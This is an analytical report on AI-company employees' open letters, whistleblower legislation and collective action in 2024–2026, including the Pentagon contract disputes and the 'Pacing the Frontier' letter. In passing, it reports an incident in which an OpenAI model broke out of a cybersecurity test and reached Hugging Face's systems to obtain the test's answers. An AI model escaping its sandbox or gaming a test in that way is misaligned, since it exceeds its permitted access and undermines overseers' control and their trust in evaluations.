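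An OpenAI engineer reading the list learned that at least four colleagues were worried enough to sign, which may have been more than she expected. Because they signed anonymously, she could not tell whether any of them was on her team or had worked on the systems that concerned her. Granovetter's simulations gave extra weight to friends, but she could not do the same without knowing whether a friend had signed. She also could not count on the four to support her in public, since an anonymous signer can drop the cause without anyone noticing.

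The public had to trust that the anonymous signers were six different people who worked, or had worked, at the companies listed for them. The letter describes no check of this, whereas a letter that employees of rival companies signed in February 2026 came with a verification procedure. The seven named signers made the others somewhat more credible, because their own reputations would have suffered if anyone had exposed a fake. Readers also could not see what the anonymous six were risking, so their signatures were weaker evidence of sincerity than Kokotajlo's.

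On the other hand, the missing names did support the signers' claim that some of them feared retaliation.

An anonymous signature can bring in another signer only if she believes that someone trustworthy has checked it. If she is waiting to learn whether colleagues agree with her, or whether the letter has enough support to succeed, a verified anonymous signature can help almost as much as a named one. If she is waiting for others to share any punishment, an anonymous signature doesn't give her a reason to sign openly. It might still persuade her to sign anonymously, particularly if time has passed and nobody has identified the earlier signers.

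The signature must also reveal something about the people whose opinions matter to a reader. "Anonymous, currently OpenAI" is more useful to an OpenAI engineer than "anonymous AI researcher". The organisers could have added each signer's team and seniority, but every detail would have made the anonymous signers easier to identify. Describing someone as a senior safety researcher, for example, might make the signature far more persuasive but leave only a dozen people who could have signed.

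### What came of the requests

The letter cannot have caused OpenAI's biggest concession on the first request, because the concession came first. Kokotajlo's refusal, the leaked documents and Piper's reporting explain the concession much better. According to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, OpenAI had also announced a new safety committee, made up largely of board members, a week before the letter.

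California partly met the second request with SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks, though only a select group of employees can use it, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The signers had wanted a process that also reached regulators and an independent organisation. The law does protect some reports to the authorities, including reports that a large developer is violating its safety framework or has made materially false statements about it.

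Critics thought legislators had weakened the law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible for protection. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, wanted good faith to be enough for an employee to make a report. Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* explains that this lower standard applies only to the internal anonymous channels, while other reports require "reasonable cause" to believe that a catastrophic risk exists.

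A reporting channel is also of little use if nobody at the other end understands the report. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* notes that California's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert, and suggests that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if no US office has the expertise to assess them. But a European office may not be able to stop an employer from retaliating against someone in San Francisco.

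Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would go further than California's law in several ways.

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Still in a Senate committee in June 2026 |
| Danger an employee can report | A catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security |
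| Who is protected when reporting such a danger | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | AI employees generally; a 2026 version adds contractors |
| Who can receive the report | Regulators, the state attorney general or management | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer |

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They think it unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who warned a government body beforehand. Under SB 53's test for dangers, the employee would have needed reason to expect a catastrophe. The federal bill would require only a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger. An employee who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and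 double back pay under the bill, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Those remedies would have been more useful to the five signers who still had jobs at AI companies than to the eight who had left.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Ted Lieu, a California congressman, put whistleblower provisions into a wider House bill and told CNBC the bill was "not designed to be controversial". A broader House draft, the Great American AI Act, also included protections, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override several state laws on AI developers. All of these measures were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them in August.

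The third request, for a culture of open criticism, is harder to assess. OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, but denied any connection. By contrast, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed in September with a departing colleague's warning that AI could kill everyone.

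The fourth request has made the least progress. SB 53 and Grassley's bill protect people who report to the authorities or their employer. Neither covers disclosures to the press or the public, so someone who published confidential information after other routes had failed would still face the risk the signers described.

### Did the letter cause any of this?

Senator Chuck Grassley's stated reason for his bill has more to do with exit agreements than with the letter. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from his office, says that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage disclosures to the government. Piper had exposed OpenAI's versions of these agreements before the letter appeared, so Congress might well have taken up the issue without the letter.

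The bill covers dangers that break no law, which fills the gap the signers complained about. But the phrase "substantial and specific" danger has been part of federal whistleblower law for decades, so the bill's drafters did not need the letter to find it. The letter's most visible contribution has been as evidence for campaigners. Two years later, Sayidali and colleagues cited its thirteen signers to show that Kokotajlo was not an isolated case. The letter probably helped turn a scandal about one company's paperwork into an argument for protecting staff across the industry, but it seems to have mattered less than the scandal did.

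A single resignation linked an insider's warning to Congress more directly. Jacob Coxon, the colleague whom Hubinger supported, was a researcher who left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. By the next day, his post explaining why had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He quit two months before any of his equity would have vested, and said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The right-to-warn signers' first request would not have protected that equity, because it covered only vested benefits.

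Two days after Coxon resigned, people familiar with talks among three senators said his departure was the main motivation for a bipartisan AI safety bill, LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the senators might not even introduce a bill before the November election.

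## Letters signed across rival companies in 2026

After Google's staff got their company to leave Project Maven, the Pentagon found other suppliers. Employees who want to end a practice, not just move it to a competitor, also need support from the competitor's staff. In February 2026, people at Google and OpenAI jointly asked their employers to refuse military terms that Anthropic had refused. In July, more than a thousand employees of several AI companies asked the US government to help prepare ways to slow AI development.

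### Assurance at two levels

Employees deciding whether to sign a joint letter want to know what their colleagues will do. Executives deciding whether to turn down a contract have a similar concern about rival companies, which may take the work if only one company refuses it. Signatures are direct evidence of what colleagues will do but only indirect evidence of what rival companies will do, because those companies' executives can ignore them.

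Two companies could face a choice like Ruth and Omar's. Each gets 6 if both refuse a customer's terms and 4 if both accept. A company that refuses alone gets 0, since it loses the business and angers the customer. If a company that accepts alone also gets 4, this is an assurance problem, and evidence that the rival will refuse can solve it. But a company that accepts alone may get 7, because it also wins the work its rival turned down, and then accepting is better whatever the rival does.

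Economists call this second case a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI development, where everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but any company that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals.

Employees can change the payoffs by making acceptance less attractive. Suppose a company that accepts loses *c* points through resignations, failed recruitment and bad press, and let *p* be the chance that its rival refuses. Refusing is worth 6*p* and accepting is worth 4 + 3*p* − *c*, so the company should refuse if *p* is above (4 − *c*)/3. If *c* is 1 or less, refusing is never the better choice. If *c* is 2, the company should refuse when it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will, and if *c* is 3, more than one-third. If *c* is above 4, it should refuse even if it expects the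 rival to accept. Learning the rival's position can therefore lead the company to refuse only if employees have already raised *c* above 1.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026, the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic make its AI available to the military for "all lawful use". Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" if it refused, and the Pentagon set a deadline of Friday 27 February. The Pentagon was also discussing classified work with Google and OpenAI, and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to it earlier that week, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

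The letter's signers accused the government of playing the companies off against each other. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Their stated aim was to "create shared understanding and solidarity" (Reece, 2026).

If Google and OpenAI both preferred to hold out together, but each doubted the other would, the signers were right. But Anthropic had refused in public, so everyone knew its position, and that did not protect it. Competitors learned from its refusal that a large customer needed another supplier. The Pentagon could also threaten companies and offer them contracts, and both methods work even on executives who know what their rivals are doing.

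The "us" in the letter refers to employees, who don't decide which military contracts their companies sign. The signatures told Google's staff what some of OpenAI's staff wanted, but they could also affect executives indirectly. If OpenAI's leaders saw that Google would face serious trouble from its own employees for accepting the terms, they had more reason to expect Google to refuse, and so more reason to refuse themselves.

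For that to work, the trouble had to look serious, and the count was small for companies of this size.

| When | Google | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 26 February, 5.30 p.m. Pacific time | More than 160 | More than 40 | More than 200 |
| Friday 27 February, before the deadline | Over 300 | Over 60 | Over 360 |
| Soon afterwards | Almost 400 | The rest | Over 450 |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 |
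| 10 March | | | Nearly 900 |
| Later count | | | Nearly 1,000 |

Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) gives the first figures, and Silberling's *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter* (2026) gives those for Friday. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) gives the breakdown for 28 February, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* gives the highest total.

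Axios put Alphabet's workforce at nearly 200,000 and OpenAI's at fewer than 10,000, so about 0.3% of Alphabet's employees and about 1% of OpenAI's had signed by 28 February. The Maven letter eventually reached 5.9%, but it had months to collect signatures and this one had two days. The total more than tripled between Thursday evening and Saturday, but the deadline was approaching and the press was covering the dispute, so the growth is weak evidence that people were responding to the count.

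According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*, more than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same two limits on military use of Gemini. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. This letter was smaller but may have worried Google more, because its signers would have been much harder to replace than a hundred randomly chosen employees.

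### Checking names without keeping them

About half of the first 450 signers withheld their names from the public. Colleagues and reporters therefore had to trust the organisers, who said they did not work for any AI company or belong to any political group. The organisers published their procedure with the letter.

Each signer first had to prove that they worked at Google or OpenAI. This let the organisers count anonymous signers without readers having to rely on the signers' own claims about where they worked. It also created a risk that employers could identify them. If a signer proves employment through a work account, for example, the employer may be able to find traces of it.

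One person then reviewed the evidence. If each person with access to a list has a 2% chance of leaking it, using five reviewers instead of one would raise the risk from 2% to almost 10%. But nobody else can catch a single reviewer's mistakes, and a dishonest reviewer could invent signers.

The organisers deleted anonymous signers' personal data within 24 hours. If they deleted every copy, neither a hacker nor a court could get the names from them after that. But the organisers could also no longer recheck a disputed signature.

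The organisers also removed duplicates, which is easy when both entries carry a name. It is harder when someone signs anonymously, waits for the record to be deleted and signs again. Keeping a scrambled code made from each person's email address could catch some repeats, but an employer with a staff directory might be able to match the codes to people, so organisers have to give up either a little secrecy or a little accuracy in the count.

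Finally, the organisers disclosed errors in the list. A handful of wrong entries barely changes a total of several hundred, and reporting them gave people some reason to trust the rest. An outsider who exposed a fake signer could have done much more damage, because critics might then have dismissed every anonymous entry. Even without those entries, the list would have had about 225 named employees when the total stood at 450.

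The procedure let employees who were afraid to be among the first sign without exposure and still add to the count. It did not help executives at one company tell whether executives at the other would hold out.

### OpenAI makes its own deal

On the day of the deadline, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to a memo cited by Engadget. He also told CNBC that he didn't think the Pentagon should threaten to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private production, against AI companies. For Google employees who wanted to know OpenAI's position, these statements were far better evidence than 60 signatures.

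But Altman had also told his employees that OpenAI was working on a Pentagon contract. He said it would include the safety guidelines Anthropic wanted, and he hoped the solution would suit other companies too, according to The Decoder. OpenAI reached its deal within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks, "seemingly agreeing to terms Anthropic had rejected", Nolan writes. The administration cancelled Anthropic's government contracts and labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation previously reserved for foreign companies.

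Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". The signers had asked their leaders to refuse permission for mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, but had not specified what contract language would count as refusing. Whether OpenAI broke with the shared position depends on how that request is read. If the aim was to prevent the two uses, a company could accept the Pentagon's general wording and argue that other safeguards prevented them, but not if the aim was to reject the wording itself.

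OpenAI later renegotiated the agreement. The letter may have contributed, but so may public criticism from two OpenAI researchers, described in WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. The Pentagon already had its replacement supplier, so better terms for OpenAI could not restore the joint refusal the signers had wanted.

Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned because of the deal. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". Nolan reports no other resignations. One departure, even a senior one, is far from the mass exit that OpenAI's board feared in 2023, so *c* in the example was probably too small.

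People kept signing after OpenAI made its deal. Some may have wanted to be on the record, while others could still hope to influence Google, which had not yet reached an agreement for classified work. Google received another letter in April, from more than 560 employees.

Contact between the two workforces also continued after the deadline. When Anthropic sued over the supply-chain label in March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief supporting the company within hours. They argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. A court brief depends more on good arguments and credible experts than on the number of signatories, and this one didn't require either employer to give up a contract.

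### A thousand names on the first day

On 28 July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of designing and training their successors. They said progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

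OpenAI had recently disclosed that its models had broken out and reached Hugging Face's systems. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models were trying to get the answers to a test they were taking. Altman described the breakout as the first safety incident he had felt physically, the Chinese technology site Huxiu reported in *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026).

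The February signers had hoped that companies would hold out once they knew where the others stood. The July signers assumed that this would not be enough, since they wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted a neutral, government-backed body to verify that a slowdown was happening and apply the same rules to everyone. In the example, such a body would impose the cost *c* that employees had failed to impose. It would have to be good at detecting violations, because if inspectors catch only half of them, a fine has to be twice as large to have the same effect.

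The evidence on how the organisers gathered names is indirect. On the first day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list as *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, with 867 named and 267 anonymous entries, 1,134 in all. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave the total as 1,324 on 2 August. So about 86% of those signers had signed by the end of the first day, whereas the February letter's first reported count was about a fifth of its eventual total.

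Most of the July signers were therefore probably recruited before anything was public. Signatures can come in very quickly, as when OpenAI's staff gathered 505 overnight in 2023, but they were reacting to an emergency at a single company, while the July letter needed people at several. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the letter was circulating, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI researchers had helped shape it. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. These sources don't show whether people who signed in private could see a running count or only heard that certain colleagues had signed.

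The organisers launched the letter with a thousand names, which avoided the risk of the count stalling in public. They put chief scientists and founders at the top of the list, so its order doesn't show who signed early. An OpenAI employee known online as "roon" joked that he had signed with his real name and the organisers had decided the pseudonym was cooler.

Participation differed greatly between companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, TheZvi quotes Andrew Trask's estimates from the evening of 28 July, which used employee numbers from LinkedIn.

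| Company | Participation rate | Employees | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |

The last rate is too high if everyone at Google could sign. It is based on an employee count far below Alphabet's total, yet the signers included a security executive from Google Cloud. Measured against Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees, the rate is about 0.1%. TheZvi also thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, since far more than 4% of the best-known names had signed.

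### What the signers now knew about each other

John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He wanted the companies to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

Schulman's wording was careful. The signers learned that many people at rival companies thought the world might need a way to slow down, but not how many thought it should slow down now. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was locked in a "deadly race" and had to slow it to survive. A colleague, Vie McCoy, signed the same letter but said she was "not in favor of stopping". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

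Suppose that 900 people in a company of 1,000 would support preparing the tools for a slowdown, and 300 of those would also support using them immediately. If all 900 sign a letter calling for preparation, a third of the signers want to slow down today. A letter calling for an immediate slowdown would collect only 300 signatures, but each would be better evidence of what the signer was ready to do.

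Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, called the letter "softpedaling" and thought it gave up too much to attract more signers. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse, he argued, the authorities would close it, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the commutes it might allow. He also suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of tests, while many signers had human extinction in mind. TheZvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was the right choice, because it allowed people who disagreed about the danger to sign together.

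Other critics thought the letter went too far. On the day of its release, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a rival statement arguing that widely available "personal superintelligence" would protect against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Huxiu reported that some academics and practitioners suspected the leading companies wanted regulation to change the rules because they were losing their lead.

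The worry about control is serious, because a body that can slow every AI company has considerable power over them. TheZvi conceded this in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, but replied that it was a reason to design the arrangement well rather than do without one. The suspicion about motives is harder to settle, because a company that sincerely feared losing control of AI and one that wanted protection from competitors could both ask for rules that bind everyone. They would be easier to tell apart if they had to accept a rule that burdened them more than their rivals, but the letter did not require that.

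### When the boss signs too

Amodei and several of Anthropic's co-founders signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, also signed. Anthropic announced that it supported the petition. OpenAI was more guarded. It said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if acceleration became extreme, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

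This may no longer count as worker coordination. In the Maven dispute, employees acted together because their employer wouldn't listen to them individually. An engineer at Anthropic who signed in July was agreeing with her chief executive, so she had little to fear and her signature put no pressure on him. The signers demanded nothing of their employers. On this view, the companies were lobbying the government for rules they wanted, and their staff made the request look less self-interested.

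Fortune (2026) reports that in June, Amodei, Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft AI, signed a letter asking Congress to require screening for trade in synthetic materials that could be used for bioweapons. Two think tanks organised the letter, and dozens of outside experts also signed it. It was not a workers' letter, but the July letter would have looked much like it if it had carried only its first twenty names.

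The case for calling the letter worker coordination starts with the other 1,300 signers, who worked for competitors and had an interest in knowing whether people doing the same job elsewhere shared their fears. Almost a quarter of the first day's signers stayed anonymous, so support from executives had not removed every reason for caution. Some signers also disagreed with their boss. At least 62 people at Meta had signed by the end of the day Zuckerberg published his opposing view, although those who signed early may not have known it was coming.

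Signing looked much like an ordinary employee protest at Meta, while at Anthropic it was closer to joining a campaign that management already supported. This may help explain why Anthropic's participation rate was three times OpenAI's. Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, so its chief executive's signature does not explain the whole difference. Strong pressure from management seems unlikely, since nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed and a missing name hardly stood out.

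Executives' signatures weaken a letter as a protest, but they help the companies trust each other. In February, 93 employees could not tell Google what OpenAI would do. In July, the people who ran research at several rivals signed one request, and two companies endorsed it. Those signatures and endorsements were much better evidence of where the companies stood, even if the companies had committed only to helping the government build something.

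### The response from Washington

Altman reportedly talked to the White House about building tools that would give the government the option to pace AI later. By September, the chief executives were asking for more than the letter's signatories had. On 11 September, Amodei said that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

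President Donald Trump rejected the idea two days later. He said that "we can put guardrails", but that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He was answering the chief executives rather than the July letter, which had asked only for preparations. But according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026), he also said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", which left little room for the kind of international effort the signers wanted. Congress was divided and inactive, and major safety legislation looked unlikely before a serious incident, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

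Amodei had also asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Competition law limits what rival companies may agree to, and Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, had named it as one obstacle to a slowdown. Employees can publish a shared opinion without binding their companies, so a joint letter is easier to produce than a joint policy, and easier for the companies to abandon.

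The part of Amodei's announcement that did not depend on Washington was a commitment to give outside evaluators access inside Anthropic. Altman said OpenAI would match it. These commitments were close to the voluntary start that Schulman had asked for, though they followed Coxon's resignation as well as the letter. They gave outsiders a better view of the race but did not slow it.

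## How employers blunt a letter

In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees joined in asking their companies to hold out against the Pentagon. Google had not yet agreed to classified work, but by April it was close to a deal. On 27 April, about 600 Google employees asked Sundar Pichai to refuse, and Google reportedly signed the contract that afternoon.

An employer that intends to go ahead with a plan its employees oppose can weaken their letter by making it riskier to sign, hiding how many people have signed, settling the matter before many have, or relying less on the people who sign. Google had done all four to some extent by 2026, though often for other reasons as well.

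### A contract signed the same afternoon

Staff at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, coordinated the letter. About two-fifths of the signers worked there and a similar share worked in the cloud division, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 20 signers were directors, senior directors or vice presidents.

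The signers wanted Google to reject all classified work because the company could not see how the military used its Gemini models on closed networks. The organisers said Google had proposed contract wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. They thought this wording could not be enforced, because the Pentagon's policy stops outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems.

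The first report of the letter, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), appeared at 12.10 p.m. Washington time. The deal was signed at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person familiar with it cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google therefore signed less than four hours after the letter became public if that was also Washington time, or just under seven hours after if it was California time.

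Google's agreement allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. Under the agreement, Gemini "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but the government can ask Google to adjust the safety settings. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "shameful" because Google could not veto any use.

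There is no evidence that Google rushed the deal to get ahead of the letter. A Pentagon official had said in March that talks were under way, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, and Google described the deal as an amendment to an existing contract. Still, the timing changed what a signature could achieve. Another name might have helped prevent the deal on Monday morning, but by Tuesday it could only help reverse it. Google would then have had to back out on a customer that had just punished Anthropic for refusing.

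Google had also signed the Maven contract before most of its staff knew about it, but the contract was due to expire, so objectors could still try to influence the decision on whether to renew it. An amendment to a continuing relationship gives objectors no such obvious date to organize around.

People kept signing anyway, and a week later the letter had around 1,000 signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune's Beatrice Nolan. Some of the 400 or so late signers may not have known the deal was done, because Google had never clearly told staff about it. Others may have wanted to be on the record, or hoped for a concession short of cancellation. The researcher wanted to use "the little leverage that exists" to get a commitment to more transparency.

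### Eight years after Maven

Among Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees, 1,000 signatures is a participation rate of 0.5%. The organisers would have needed about 11,800 signatures to match the final rate of the Maven letter.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest signature count | Nearly 5,000 | About 1,000 |
| Participation rate at Alphabet | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Internal forums | A company social network and many mailing lists | Google had closed the network and many of the lists |
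| Job market | Alphabet was adding more than 30 people a day | Technology companies were cutting staff |
| Rival suppliers | Pentagon had to find a replacement for Google | At least five other companies had agreed to similar terms |
| Weapons policy | The protest led to a written pledge | Google had removed the pledge |

The low rate understates support for the letter in the part of the company that mattered most to the contract. If two-fifths of the later signers also worked at DeepMind, about 400 people in the laboratory that builds Gemini signed it. One person involved in the letter told the Financial Times, whose report The Irish Times republished, that there was "almost total consensus" against the programme there, though campaigners may misjudge the views of colleagues who have not spoken up.

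Google had removed the pledge, along with a related one on surveillance, from its AI Principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post that cited global competition for AI leadership. He also argued that the world had changed since Google bought DeepMind in 2014, that several companies now offered advanced models, and that American technology companies had a duty to help defend the country. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

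The old pledge might not have blocked the Gemini deal, since it covered technologies whose main purpose was to injure people and Gemini is a general-purpose model. But while the pledge stood, employees who objected to military work could ask executives to keep their word. Such a request is safer to sign than a demand for a new policy, and more awkward for executives to refuse. Google deleted the pledge 14 months before the letter, which made a protest look less likely to succeed. This matters most to employees who will sign only if they expect to win.

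Google had more to lose by refusing because rival suppliers OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to similar terms. In the earlier example of two companies choosing whether to accept a customer's terms, a company that refused alone got 0. By April, Google's executives had seen this happen to Anthropic, which lost its government contracts. When a rival is certain to accept, employees in that example can't rely on their employer's doubts about what the rival will do. They can make refusal worthwhile only by reducing their employer's payoff from accepting by more than 4 points.

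Google also had more business at stake. It had won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in 2022, and by March 2026 it was supplying the Pentagon's workforce of three million with Gemini agents for unclassified work.

Google said it was proud to be part of "a broad consortium" of companies, including its competitors, providing AI to the military, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*. Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, defended the company's position on principle in a memo to staff the day after the letter. *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* quotes him as writing that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies". An executive who believes this is unlikely to change course because of a letter, even one with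 many signatures.

Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned from Google over Maven in 2018, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened staff and made organising harder. She said companies wanted to move money into AI, which they thought "may even be able to replace engineers". She was describing the current company as an outsider, but the DeepMind researcher agreed that shrinking workforces had made it harder to resist.

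DeepMind's researchers may be an exception. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, staff told Steinhorn (2026) that the company could not easily replace them, worried about losing them and had not laid anyone off in years. Steinhorn is sympathetic to their attempt to form a union, and her sources had reason to sound confident. Still, both accounts can be true if Google has become less dependent on most of its engineers but not on the few hundred who build its best models.

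### Keeping the count out of sight

Google began restricting internal discussion soon after Maven. In September 2018, an employee posted a memo about Dragonfly, the censored search engine Google was planning for China, on a mailing list for ethical concerns. The Intercept (2018) reported that the memo soon disappeared from the list and that human resources contacted people who had opened or saved it.

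The following year, Walker warned all staff that they could be fired for opening documents marked "need to know" without permission. He later clarified that Google usually dismissed people only for intentional violations that caused leaks, privacy risks or harm to colleagues, according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Exec's Internal Email On Its Data Leak Policy Has Rattled Employees*. One employee called the policy "a total collapse of Google culture", Fortune (2019) reported. A group of programmers built a tool that let colleagues automatically email Walker every time they opened any document.

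Laura Nolan said the company also shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists. Maven's opponents had found each other there in 2018. By May 2026, according to the DeepMind researcher, some employees did not know that the letter against the classified contract existed.

A letter that loses part of its audience can lose a much larger share of its signatures. In the invented firm of 1,000, the letter reached 680 signatures because 20 committed employees were enough to bring in the 60 who would sign only after seeing 20 names. If only half of each group hears about the letter, 10 people sign, the next 30 keep waiting for 20 names, and the count stops at 10. A real workforce is unlikely to be so finely balanced, but the loss will still be disproportionate for any letter that depends on a cascade.

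Closed forums can't explain all of the fall in participation. In July 2026, union leaders gave Pichai and three other executives a petition for layoff protections signed by 4,500 Google workers, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). Staff could evidently still collect thousands of signatures when a union organised the petition and it concerned their own jobs. So part of the gap between 2018 and April 2026 probably reflects how much employees cared about the issue, or how safe they felt raising it.

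An employer can also hide evidence that objections work. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for drone swarms. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but records Bloomberg reviewed showed the decision followed an internal ethics review. Bloomberg published the story on the day Google confirmed the classified deal. If employees had known the real reason in February, they would have had a recent example of Google giving up military work on ethical grounds, and some might have thought a letter was more worth signing.

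### Dismissals and the risk of signing

Suppose the staff of the invented firm come to expect their employer to dismiss six signers instead of five. If fear of dismissal sets their thresholds, each threshold rises by a fifth, so the 60 people who needed to see 20 names before signing now need to see 24. Only the 20 committed employees sign, and the letter ends with 20 names instead of 680.

Employers seldom dismiss people for signing an open letter, and the best-known dismissals at Google and Microsoft followed other kinds of protest. In April 2024, Google dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins at its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The number later rose to about 50. Google said the protesters had physically impeded colleagues' work and kept them out of its facilities. The group that organized the sit-ins said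 some of those dismissed had been bystanders, which Google denied.

Microsoft dismissed an employee who interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary event in April 2025 to protest the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology. That August, it dismissed four more after protests at its headquarters, including a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. The company cited serious breaches of its policies and code of conduct.

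These dismissals may have frightened employees who would only ever have signed a letter. But both companies attributed their decisions to what protesters had physically done, so employees who believed the companies, rather than the campaigners' account of the bystanders, could conclude that signing was still fairly safe.

An earlier case at Google was less clear-cut. In November 2019, the company dismissed four employees for what it called, in an internal memo, "clear and repeated violations" of its data security policies. It complained that staff had been sharing information outside the company, including colleagues' names and details. Google had a legitimate interest in preventing that. But it dismissed the four during a period of employee organising, and people who share documents to organise a protest can easily break such policies.

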